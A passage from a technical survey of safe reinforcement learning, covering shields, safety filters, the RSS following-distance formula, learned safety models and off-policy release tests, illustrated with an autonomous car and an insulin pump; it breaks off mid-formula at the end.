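This rule does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to the car. The probabilities are far too high for real driving but make the arithmetic easy. Suppose every trip ends at a junction with an unavoidable 10% chance of a crash. Before it, the car has two chances to overtake, each with a further 10% chance of a crash. If the car overtakes once and then drives as safely as possible, its total risk is 19%, which is less than twice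 the minimum of 10%. A shield with $\delta=0.5$ therefore allows it. At the second chance, the risks to compare are again 19% and 10%, so the shield allows the car to overtake again. A policy that overtakes both times has a 27.1% chance of crashing. With ten chances to overtake, the figure would be about 69%, although each decision would still pass the test.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) solve this in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by adding a budget for the remaining risk to the state. When the controller picks an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and each must be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state. Suppose the car's limit is 20%. If it overtakes once, its remaining budget $x$ must satisfy $0.1+0.9x\le 0.2$, so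 $x$ is at most about 11%. Overtaking again would need 19%, so the shield allows it only as a rare random choice.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a controller behind this shield reaches an unsafe state with at most the stated probability, both during training and in use. They assume a finite number of states and known transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. Value iteration, the usual algorithm for computing the lowest achievable risk, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. They therefore use variants that give a guaranteed upper bound.

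The budget condition applies at every step, so changing the policy partway through an episode does not weaken it, as long as the update carries over the remaining budget. If a pump restarted at noon with a full day's budget, the patient could face almost twice the intended risk that day.

#### What no shield can do

When the limit on the probability of unsafe behavior is zero, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. For each limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state problem in which no shield can do both, which proves that the combination is impossible in general.

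The proof also applies to the pump. Suppose a patient exercises on a random half of all days, a certain large dose always causes a severe low, and the limit is 50%. A policy that gives the dose only on exercise days or only on rest days is within the limit. A policy that gives it every day always causes a severe low and exceeds the limit. On an exercise day, the shield can detect the large dose but not what the policy would have done on a rest day. If the shield allows the dose on both kinds of day, it never stops the third policy, and if it blocks the dose on either kind, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

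Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the situations that did not occur, so it keeps to the limit but blocks many safe policies. An optimistic shield assumes the best, so it never interferes with a safe policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. They also define saturated shields, which keep to the limit and cannot permit any further policy without breaking it. They prove that one always exists, but there are usually many. In the example, one saturated shield would allow the large dose on exercise days and another would allow it on rest days. Two manufacturers could therefore submit correct shields that permit different policies.

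They also show that a shield can start out strict and gain permissions from recorded behaviour, as long as software checks the worst-case total risk before each addition and the new permission takes effect in the next episode. If the shield changes at every step instead, the guarantee can fail even though every version of the shield is safe. For example, such a shield would add permission for the large dose on an exercise day and the other permission on a rest day. Each permission is within the limit by itself, but the patient would have a severe low on either kind of day. A pump runs without a break, so its manufacturer would have to define when one episode ends and the next begins.

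### Safety filters for continuous control

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so an engineer cannot list the states and delete the unsafe ones. Control engineers instead define a set of safe states mathematically and use a safety filter, the continuous counterpart of a shield, to keep the system inside it.

One way to do this is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given time, for any disturbance within stated bounds. For the car, these bounds might cover road slope, tyre grip and the other driver's braking. Software can rarely compute the set exactly, so it computes a larger set that contains it. If the larger set includes no collision, neither does the true one. Brunke and colleagues describe a related method, tube-based model predictive control. The controller plans with a simplified model and tightened limits, while a second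 control law keeps the real system within a "tube" around the plan. The proof needs a known bound on the disturbances, and the simplified model is typically linear.

A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\kappa\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not go any further.

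Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $D$ and can brake at $b$. A suitable function is $h=D-v^2/2b$, the distance that would be left over after full braking. The condition then limits the car's acceleration to

$$a\ \le\ b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 20 m/s, with brakes that achieve 6 m/s² and an obstacle 60 m away, $h$ is 26.7 m. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 per second, the filter requires the car to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If $\kappa$ is 1, the car may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In both cases the filter requires full braking when $h$ reaches zero. The choice of $\kappa$ therefore affects comfort and how much the learner can try, while safety depends on $b$. The formula assumes that the filter acts continuously. A real filter that checks every 0.1 seconds lets the car travel 2 m between checks, so the engineer must add a margin.

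The Simplex design uses two controllers. A complex one, which may learn, runs the machine most of the time, and a simple backup takes over when a monitor finds that the next command could lead to a state from which the backup could not recover. Aviation has a standard for designs of this kind, known there as run-time assurance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) states the condition for a finite model. The learner's action goes through if the backup controller works from every state the action could lead to, and otherwise the backup acts. The proof is the same induction as before, and the engineer needs to verify only the backup and the monitor.

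The timing of the switch to the backup matters as much as the backup. Suppose the pump's backup is to stop delivery, and each unit of active insulin will lower this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. At a reading of 120 with two active units, stopping the pump is too late, because glucose would still fall to 40. To keep glucose at 70 or above without food, the monitor must block any dose that would raise active insulin above 1.25 units at that reading.

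### The safe distance between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a formula for the gap that a car must keep from the car ahead. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), their mathematical version of the legal duty to drive with reasonable care. They consider the worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. During its reaction time $\rho$, the car behind may still be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$, and after that it brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder. If the speeds of the two cars are $v_r$ (rear) and $v_f$ (front), the smallest safe gap is

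$$d=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}\right\}.$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 6 m/s². The lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The following car covers 10.25 m while reacting, reaching 21 m/s, and another 36.75 m while braking. The lead car stops in 25 m. The required gap is $10.25+36.75-25=22.0$ m.

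For the simplest case, a single lane in which the car ahead never reverses, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. A collision can only happen after the gap has become smaller than $d$. When the gap reaches $d$, the car has exactly enough room to react and brake, so it can always stop or return to a safe gap. The same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks to $d$ again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, contains separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars travelling towards each other. If another driver cuts in and leaves only 10 m, the car can respond correctly and still crash. RSS is designed to ensure that the car does not cause an accident, because no car on a busy road can be guaranteed not to be hit.

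The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses its speed, so it survives every update to the policy. It does depend on the numbers in the formula:

| What differs from the example | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 m |
| The lead car is travelling at 18 m/s | 26.8 m |
| The lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| The reaction time is 1 s | 36.3 m |
| The car's own brakes achieve only 4 m/s² | 40.4 m |
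| The shield treats the lead car as standing still | 47.0 m |

Suppose the car's braking is 6 m/s² in the model, but worn brakes or a wet road reduce it to 4 m/s². The shield will permit a gap of 22.0 m when the car needs 40.4 m. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. This can happen even though the proof is correct and the shield works as designed, because both rely on the model's braking figure.

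### If the model is wrong

The pump has the same weakness. If each unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 40, the limit of 1.25 active units lets glucose fall from 120 to 45.

One reply is that the model need not be exact. Alshiekh and colleagues require only that the abstraction include everything the real system can do, so their tank model gives a range for the inflow. An engineer who knew only that a unit lowers glucose by 30 to 60 mg/dL could use 60 throughout, which would reduce the limit to 0.83 units. The certifier would then have to check a range, which is much easier to support with evidence than an exact value. For the car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that regulators set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads. This would settle which assumptions a manufacturer may make, but a particular car's brakes might still not match them.

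The shield can also check its model against what it observes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that the abstraction rules out proves that the abstraction is wrong. Their correctness proof no longer applies after that, so a device should record the event and switch to a more cautious mode. This check works well for the tank, where an unexpected rise of three litres in a second shows up immediately, but it works badly for brakes, because a car may go months without braking hard and the first hard stop may be an emergency. The manufacturer would therefore need regular brake tests as well as the log.

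A developer may also try to learn the model, or do without a complete one. For instance, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train an estimator to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely, but a guarantee would then depend on the estimator's accuracy.

### If the sensors are wrong

The induction assumes that the shield receives the true state. Brunke and colleagues, like many who work on safe control, set aside the problem of estimating the state from sensors. This omission is serious for the car. If its radar reads 20 m/s when the lead car is travelling at 18 m/s, the car will keep a gap of 22.0 m when it needs 26.8 m.

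If the error has a known bound, the shield can assume the worst value within it. For example, a shield could handle this case by subtracting 2 m/s from every reading of the lead car's speed. The pump's shield can likewise assume that blood glucose is already lower than a lagging sensor's reading. But the shield has no reading to correct when the perception software fails to detect a car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that engineers can test perception separately from driving decisions, using recordings for which the correct answers are known. They also say that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect each object, and that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to reach their target of one fatality per billion hours. So few hours could be enough because the failure probabilities of independent systems multiply. If two independent systems each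 failed in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. However, low sun or heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser scanner together, so the certifier needs evidence of independence as well as the two failure rates.

Perception also limits the argument that a fixed shield covers all updates. Manufacturers often retrain the network that detects other vehicles, and if the shield uses that network's output, a new version changes the shield's inputs even if the shield itself stays the same. To make the argument, a manufacturer must either give the shield its own unchanging sensors or test each new perception network as a change to the shield.

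### If the shield is too strict

Wide margins can limit how much the system learns. Jansen and colleagues note that strict shields limit exploration and that sometimes no policy can satisfy them. Treating every car ahead as stationary would require a 47 m gap at 20 m/s, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. At a reading of 120, the pump's limit of 1.25 active units would block an ordinary breakfast dose.

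Alshiekh and colleagues partly answer this by proving that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far would make that action risky, whatever the learner did next. A shield that is too strict is therefore a sign of a vague model, and an engineer can relax it by making the model more precise. For example, the pump's model could include meals that the patient announces, which would allow the breakfast dose. But the proof would then assume that the patient eats the meal, so it would no longer cover a patient who doses and is called away before eating.

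A fixed shield also stays equally strict however much data the device collects. After a year of use, the pump may have collected good evidence that a patient tolerates more insulin than the shield allows, but to use that evidence the manufacturer would have to change the model and produce a new proof. This is acceptable to a certifier because the learner can still improve within the limits, and any loosening becomes a separate change that someone has to justify.

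### If the learner comes to depend on the shield

Suppose the pump's learner keeps selecting a dose of 6 units an hour and a post-posed shield cuts each dose to 3. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the learner for the blocked action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. If it gets the reward, nothing trains the learner to stop selecting 6 units. A penalty will tend to make it stop, but the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield must stay on after learning ends. A certifier should therefore treat the shield as a permanent part of the device and assess what happens when it fails, because the policy behind it may be more dangerous than one trained without a shield.

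Dependence also makes errors in the model more dangerous. If the car earns more reward for a shorter gap, the learner will tend to settle at the smallest gap the shield allows. A human driver who usually keeps a gap of 40 m would rarely find out that the brakes were weaker than expected, but a car that spends most of its time at 22.0 m has no spare distance on any trip.

Jin and colleagues point out that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck there without finishing its task. Their shield checks several steps ahead. When it finds a problem, it uses a model to simulate how the learner and the shield would interact, so that the robot can pick a safe action that also makes progress. They argue that with a complete model, a long enough horizon and suitable settings, the robot's behaviour approaches the best possible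 under the shield, but only if the surroundings do not change. The performance claim therefore does not apply in traffic, where the surroundings do change, but the safety proof still applies as long as the backup controller's model covers the other vehicles.

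## Guarantees when the safety model is learned from data

A shield needs a model of the machine or the patient, but often nobody has an accurate one. The manufacturer can estimate the model from data, but some of the data can come only from actions that nobody yet knows to be safe. To find out how often a 4-unit dose at a glucose reading of 120 mg/dL causes a severe low, someone has to give that dose at that reading many times. The methods below either assume that something else is available, such as a simulator, a backup controller or a list of candidate models, or allow some accidents at the start.

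### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from estimated probabilities and allow for the errors in the estimates:

1. In a simulator, try each action in each state many times and count where it leads.
2. Put a confidence interval around each transition probability. If 20 of 1,000 simulated doses lead to a low, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%.
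3. Assume that at every step an adversary picks the worst probabilities inside the intervals, and compute the lowest risk the controller can still guarantee from each state.
4. Give the controller a budget of risk, as in the probabilistic shield described earlier. Allow a choice only if the budgets it passes on to the next states, averaged under the worst probabilities, fit within the current budget.

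In the earlier example, a car with a 20% limit on its crash risk could overtake once before a junction, because overtaking and the junction each carried a 10% chance of a crash, for a total of 19%. If the intervals for these two chances run from 8% to 12%, the worst case is 22.6% and the shield blocks overtaking. Once the intervals narrow to between 9.5% and 10.5%, the worst case is 19.9% and the shield allows it. With very few samples, the interval for the junction alone might extend above 20%, and then no shield could meet the limit.

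Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit during and after learning. In their experiments, they set 95% confidence that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, so the proof could fail to apply to the shields of up to one in 20 learned models.

The experiments used a media-streaming buffer, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required probability of safety. A shield built from the estimates without intervals often failed to meet it at small and moderate sample sizes. However, each evaluation covered only 45 episodes, 15 in each of three repetitions, and a system with a violation rate of 6% could still complete 45 safe episodes in a row. The theorem is therefore much better evidence for the safety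 probability than the experiments are.

The intervals account for the limited number of samples, but not for differences between the simulator and the patient. If the simulated patient never has a fever, more samples will not reveal how a fever changes the response to insulin. An event that never occurs in the samples may also still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which transitions can happen, or that every possible transition has at least a stated minimum probability. If that minimum were 1 in 1,000, an insulin tube blockage that occurs once in 100,000 steps would violate the assumption.

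### How many samples a shield needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of the data required. To estimate one probability to within $\varepsilon$, with at most a chance $\delta$ of a larger error, it is enough to take

$$N=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent samples. For an error of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, $N$ is about 38,000. But a shield needs all its probabilities to be right at once. For 1,000 of them, the usual method splits the permitted chance of error equally, so $\delta$ falls from 0.001 to 0.000001 for each and $N$ rises to about 72,500. Extra confidence is therefore fairly cheap, whereas halving the error takes four times as many samples.

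The simple pump model has 100 states and five hourly rates, which makes 500 combinations. If each combination has two possible outcomes and the pump uses every combination equally often, the model would need about 36 million hours of data, or 1.5 million patient-days. In practice, a pump run cautiously would rarely use the dangerous combinations, so estimating their outcome probabilities would take far longer.

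An error of 0.01 is also too large, because errors can add up over 24 hourly steps and make the estimated daily risk wrong by as much as 0.24. Keeping the daily error below 0.001 would require an error below about 0.00004 at each step, and by Hoeffding's formula that would take about 4 billion samples for each probability.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are much narrower for rare events. If a dose causes no lows in about 1,400 uses, the upper end of its interval is 0.01. After about 350,000 uses without a low, it falls to 0.00004. The manufacturer therefore needs much less data, but gets the full reduction only for doses that have never caused a low.

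### Learning the shield during use

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield without a simulator that can start from any state. The engineer supplies a graph of which states can follow which, and the software uses the controller's own experience to estimate an interval for the probability of each transition. By default, it recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if, even in the worst case within those intervals, the controller could have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action passes, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

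A cautious shield blocks actions with little data because they might be dangerous. This can keep the shield from improving, since no new data arrive about the blocked actions. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the controller choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. In a pump that decides every five minutes, this would mean about 14 unshielded random doses a day. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the learner missed better routes in two of their five simulated tasks.

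Each experiment was run 100 times. In one task, the controller had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 3.9% with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, even though the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield mostly used its fallback rule in that task, and it also does not account for risk the controller has already taken.

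Pessimism did not always improve safety. In the aircraft task, the cautious shields kept the controller on the first acceptable route it found, because less familiar states had wider intervals and so appeared more dangerous. Safety also depended on the length of the lookahead. In a task with a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, the controller took the risky road when the shield's lookahead was 75 steps or less, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road. An insulin pump's shield would fail in a similar way if its lookahead were one hour, because insulin keeps working for several hours.

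One of Brorholt and colleagues' estimators uses Hoeffding's inequality to give 90% confidence, for a single calculation of the shield, that the true model lies inside the intervals. The remaining 10% chances of error add up over successive calculations, so after ten of them this simple bound guarantees nothing about the whole period. The default estimator has no such guarantee even for a single calculation. A certifier should therefore treat adaptive shielding as supported by experiments but not proven safe during training.

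### Three amounts of prior knowledge

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train two policies together, one to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the chance of ever breaking a safety rule. The controller may take a proposed action only if the backup policy could afterwards keep the risk below an allowance for that step. Otherwise the backup policy acts. If the allowances add up to no more than the total limit, and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the system stays within the limit whatever the reward-seeking policy proposes. RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the software works out the risk:

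- In exact mode, the engineer supplies the transition probabilities, so the guarantee applies from the first action.
- In model-based mode, the software estimates the probabilities by counting. The guarantee begins after enough visits to every combination of state and action.
- In model-free mode, the software learns the risk of each action directly, without a model. The proof covers only what happens as the amount of experience grows without limit.

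For model-based mode, the number of visits needed to each combination grows as

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 S\,\log\frac{AS}{\delta},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps within which any unsafe action must reveal itself, and $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the risk allowed at one step. If the hourly pump divides a daily limit of 1 in 1,000 equally among 24 steps, it needs about 33 trillion visits to each combination, ignoring constants and the logarithm. These visits include doses that the shield ought to block. The pump would have to give a dangerous dose trillions of times before it had a proof that the shield would block it.

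Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on small simulated problems. It reached the required probability of safety in almost all of them, falling short mainly in the larger ones, where the software had more to explore and estimate. Even in exact mode, the measured safety rate on a media-streaming task was 95.1%, below the required 96%. The measurement covered ten runs of 100 episodes, so chance could explain the difference.

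### Starting from a backup controller

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger where there are few data nearby. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to predict whether a backup controller could recover after the learner's next action. The engineer must supply the backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup is in control.

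At each step, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the learner took its proposed action and the backup then controlled the system for several steps. It surrounds each predicted state with a region of uncertainty. If all these regions are safe and the last one lies within the invariant set, the learner may act. Otherwise the backup takes over. The learner practises new policies without a shield only inside the learned model, where exploration puts no one at risk.

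The proof assumes that the system responds smoothly and that the stated uncertainty is accurate. It also adds up the small risk permitted at each step. If a pump allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 at each five-minute decision, the total would pass 100% within a year, and the bound would no longer guarantee anything.

Goodall and Belardinelli ran ten simulated tasks five times each and measured no safety violations at the end of training. Some occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to estimate their uncertainty accurately. A simulated hopping robot stayed upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learner never controlled it.

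Computing an invariant set also requires a model. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli designed the backup using a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, which the developer of a real robot would not have. A certifier should therefore ask for evidence supporting both the invariant set and the learned model.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) describes an earlier method, VELM, which needs no backup controller at the start. VELM searches for formulas, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines, that fit the observed transitions. It puts an error band around each prediction, as wide as the largest error seen so far. It then makes a simpler, linear copy of the neural network's policy and adjusts the copy until VELM can verify that every state the copy could reach during the task is safe. The neural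 network may act only if its next state would be in this verified set.

VELM keeps the system safe through step $t$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$ if the chance of a transition falling outside the error band is at most $\delta$ at each step. With $\delta=0.001$, this again allows about a 25% chance of a violation in a pump's day. The value of $\delta$ is also hard to establish. If future transitions were like past ones, the next error would have about a 1 in $n+1$ chance of exceeding the largest of $n$ earlier errors. But a learner enters new states, where past errors may be a poor guide.

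VELM's first policy runs without a shield because there are no data yet to build one from. In ten simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control, Wang and Zhu found almost no violations after that first policy. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that predicts only about five steps ahead. This is good evidence that verified long-range prediction helps, but a clinical system could not run an unshielded first policy on a patient.

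### Keeping several models until data rule them out

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) avoids an unsafe first period by starting with several possible models, each with its own controller and proof. New models are created through verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together. For example, an update might add an error term to the model of a car's motion, tighten the controller's limits to match, and adjust the proof, which theorem-proving software can check.

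During use, the controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it discards a model when an observation contradicts it. Suppose a car's brakes might achieve 4, 6 or 8 m/s². In the earlier example at 20 m/s, the car must start with the 40.4 m gap that the weakest brakes would need. If a hard stop shows that the brakes achieve 6 m/s², the software discards the other two models and the car may close the gap to 22.0 m. Gentle braking would fit all three models, so it would rule out none. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe an active version that explores by choosing, from the actions proved safe under every remaining model, those likely to rule out a model, such as a brief hard stop on an empty road.

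The guarantee applies from the first action if at least one model in the set is accurate and some action is always safe under all of them. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, using a set that included an accurate model. An unknown factor changed the effect of acceleration from one episode to the next. The method avoided every safety violation, and over 1,000 training episodes it had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method. If the models for an insulin pump included only glucose drops of 30, 40, 50 or 60 mg/dL per unit of insulin, the proof would not cover a patient whose glucose drops by 70 mg/dL.

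### When each guarantee begins

| Method | Main assumption at the start | When its guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | The simulator matches reality | At the first real action, with a stated confidence |
| Adaptive shielding | The engineer knows which transitions are possible | Never during training, because random actions bypass the shield |
| RECREG, exact mode | The engineer knows the transition probabilities | At the first action |
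| RECREG, model-based mode | Unsafe actions reveal themselves within a known number of steps | After enough visits to every state and action |
| RECREG, model-free mode | Same as model-based mode | Only in the limit of unlimited experience |
| Gaussian process recovery | The backup controller and its invariant set are correct | Once the model's uncertainty is accurate |
| VELM | Simple formulas can describe the system | After the first policy, if the error band is reliable |
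| Model updates | At least one model in the set is accurate | At the first action |

The methods whose guarantee holds from the first action assume the most about the system. With the others, the manufacturer has to collect early data without that guarantee. Carmakers can do this on a closed track with no one in the car's path. An insulin pump can learn a patient's response only by giving that patient insulin, so its early learning would need close supervision and a reliable backup.

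### When the car or the patient changes

These guarantees assume that the system does not change after the software has learned about it. Drift, such as brake wear or a change in a patient's insulin sensitivity, leaves narrow intervals around outdated values, which undermines these guarantees just as it undermines the pessimistic CMDP algorithms.

Suppose a certain insulin dose at a certain glucose reading has caused low blood sugar in 2% of 72,500 uses, with an interval of 1% to 3%. The patient then becomes more sensitive to insulin, and the true rate rises to 6%. If the software pools old and new data, its estimate moves slowly while its interval keeps narrowing. By Hoeffding's formula, the interval would not contain 6% until the new uses outnumbered the old by 15 to 1, which would take about 1.1 million more uses. Until then, the shield might keep allowing the dose based on an interval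 that excludes the true rate.

Gaussian processes have a similar weakness. With fixed settings, the uncertainty of a prediction depends on where past observations lie, but not on their results or their age. A new reading that contradicts the model therefore shifts the prediction without widening its uncertainty. Re-estimating the noise in the data can widen the uncertainty, but only after enough contradictory readings have arrived.

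#### Forgetting old data

The software could use only recent data, such as the last 90 days. If the pump gave this dose at this reading ten times a day, that would be 900 uses. At the confidence used for 1,000 joint probabilities, Hoeffding's interval would extend about nine percentage points on either side of the estimate. For a dose that had caused no lows in that time, the Clopper-Pearson interval would reach about 1.6%. That is much more useful but still far above a limit of 1 in 1,000.

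A shorter window follows changes faster but leaves wider intervals, so the shield has to block more actions. The window also contains older data, so its average lags behind changes in the patient. If the chance of a low rose steadily by one percentage point a month, the 90-day average would be about 1.5 points below the current chance. A guarantee based on recent data must therefore include a limit on how fast the patient can change, and the certifier would need clinical evidence for that limit.

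Fulton and Platzer's software instead discards contradicted models permanently within a task, but can restore the full set when a new subtask begins. In the braking example, the 4 m/s² model might be wrong when the brakes are new and right two years later. If the car restored all three models at the start of each trip, it would keep a 40.4 m gap until a hard stop ruled out the weakest brakes again. Restoring the models protects against brake wear between trips, but not against a road that becomes wet during a trip.

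#### Detecting a change

Wang and Zhu's software learns new formulas whenever the next state falls outside the predicted range. They introduced this rule to save computing time, but it also detects some changes in the system's behaviour. Because the software keeps its old data, the new error band has to cover both the old and new behaviour. This makes the shield more cautious after a change, but the rule gives no protection until a state falls outside the predicted range.

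Detecting a change in a single probability can be slow. A simple test would need about 600 new uses of the dose to detect that the chance of a low had risen from 2% to 6%, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and a 1 in 100 chance of missing the change. The patient would have about 36 lows during the test, instead of the 12 expected at the old rate. A test that checked the total after each use could often stop sooner, but only after some extra lows. Ordinary driving may not reveal worn brakes until an emergency.

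The software also needs a rule for what to do after it detects a change. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every model remaining in its set. If observations ruled out every model, all actions would meet this condition, so the algorithm would allow any of them. Their theorem excludes this case by assuming that an accurate model is always in the set. A product could not rely on that assumption, so the manufacturer would have to program it to switch to a backup controller when the set becomes empty.

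#### Falling back to the baseline policy

Returning to the baseline policy after detecting a change is sensible only if the baseline is still safe. A baseline that keeps a 40.4 m gap at 20 m/s remains safe if the car's brakes weaken from 6 to 4 m/s², but not if they weaken to 3 m/s², because the car then needs 58.8 m. The invariant set in Gaussian process recovery could also become wrong after such a change, because the engineer computes it before release.

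The engineer therefore has to verify the baseline for a range of conditions rather than for the system as it was at release. This again requires a fixed shield with a known, deliberately broad model. If a learned model can only add restrictions to that shield, it cannot invalidate the shield's proof, even when the learned model's data are old. A learned model that can relax the restrictions may let the learner perform better, but current evidence has to support what it permits.

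For the car, regular brake tests could provide that evidence. Suppose a test measures braking at 6 m/s² and engineers have shown that wear can reduce this by at most 0.2 m/s² before the next test. On a dry road, the car would then need a gap of 23.3 m instead of 22.0 m, a small increase that would keep the guarantee valid between tests. The pump has no equally harmless test, because measuring a patient's current response to insulin means giving insulin and seeing how far glucose falls.

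## Testing each update before it is released

Although the pump has no harmless way to test a patient's response, its records show what happened after every dose it has given. A manufacturer can use these records to test a new policy, estimating what it would do before it controls any insulin. The learner may propose any policy, but the pump uses only policies that pass this test.

### Estimating the effect of a policy that has not run

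Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The usual method is importance weighting, which gives a recorded day more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The weight of a day is

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of each day's result multiplied by its weight.

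Suppose the old policy gives a standard breakfast dose on 90 mornings out of 100 and a larger dose on the other ten, chosen at random. Glucose is low for 2% of the day after the standard dose and 6% after the larger one. The new policy would give each dose on half of mornings. Mornings with the larger dose get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average is 4% of the day with low glucose, which is what the new policy would produce.

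Unlike a shield, this method doesn't require a model of the patient's body, but it does require the probability with which the old policy chose each dose, so the pump has to log that probability along with the dose. If a shield sometimes replaces the learner's choice, the pump must log the probability of the dose it actually delivered.

The weights for all the decisions in a day are multiplied together, which can make the estimate very erratic. If the new policy were 10% more likely than the old one to take each of a day's 288 actions, that day would have a weight of more than 800 billion.

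### A release test with a confidence bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn this estimate into a release test. The user chooses a minimum expected reward and a permitted chance of error, $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to pick a single candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
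3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected reward.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or above the minimum. Otherwise, report that no solution was found and keep the old policy.

Splitting the data prevents the software from choosing a policy just because it did well by chance on the test data. If the software tested two policies on the same data, with a 5% chance of error for each, its chance of releasing a bad one could be as high as 10%.

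Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality, which they introduced in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), caps very large weighted results and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Student's t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap recomputes the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The t-test and the bootstrap need less data, but their true error rates can exceed $\delta$.

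The methods differ greatly in how much data they need. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the concentration inequality needed 900 episodes to approve an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. When the algorithm ran repeatedly, the bootstrap approved improvements with as few as 50. All three methods wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, against a permitted 5%. If a pump with one episode a day needed similar amounts of data, its first update would take between seven weeks and two and a half years.

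The guarantee assumes that the process generating the data does not change, and Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate if the process does change. Drift in a patient's insulin sensitivity therefore weakens this test, just as drift weakens a learned shield.

### Seldonian algorithms and insulin doses

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the idea to any measure of harm that the user can define. If $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns and $g$ is positive when that policy is unacceptable, the algorithm must satisfy

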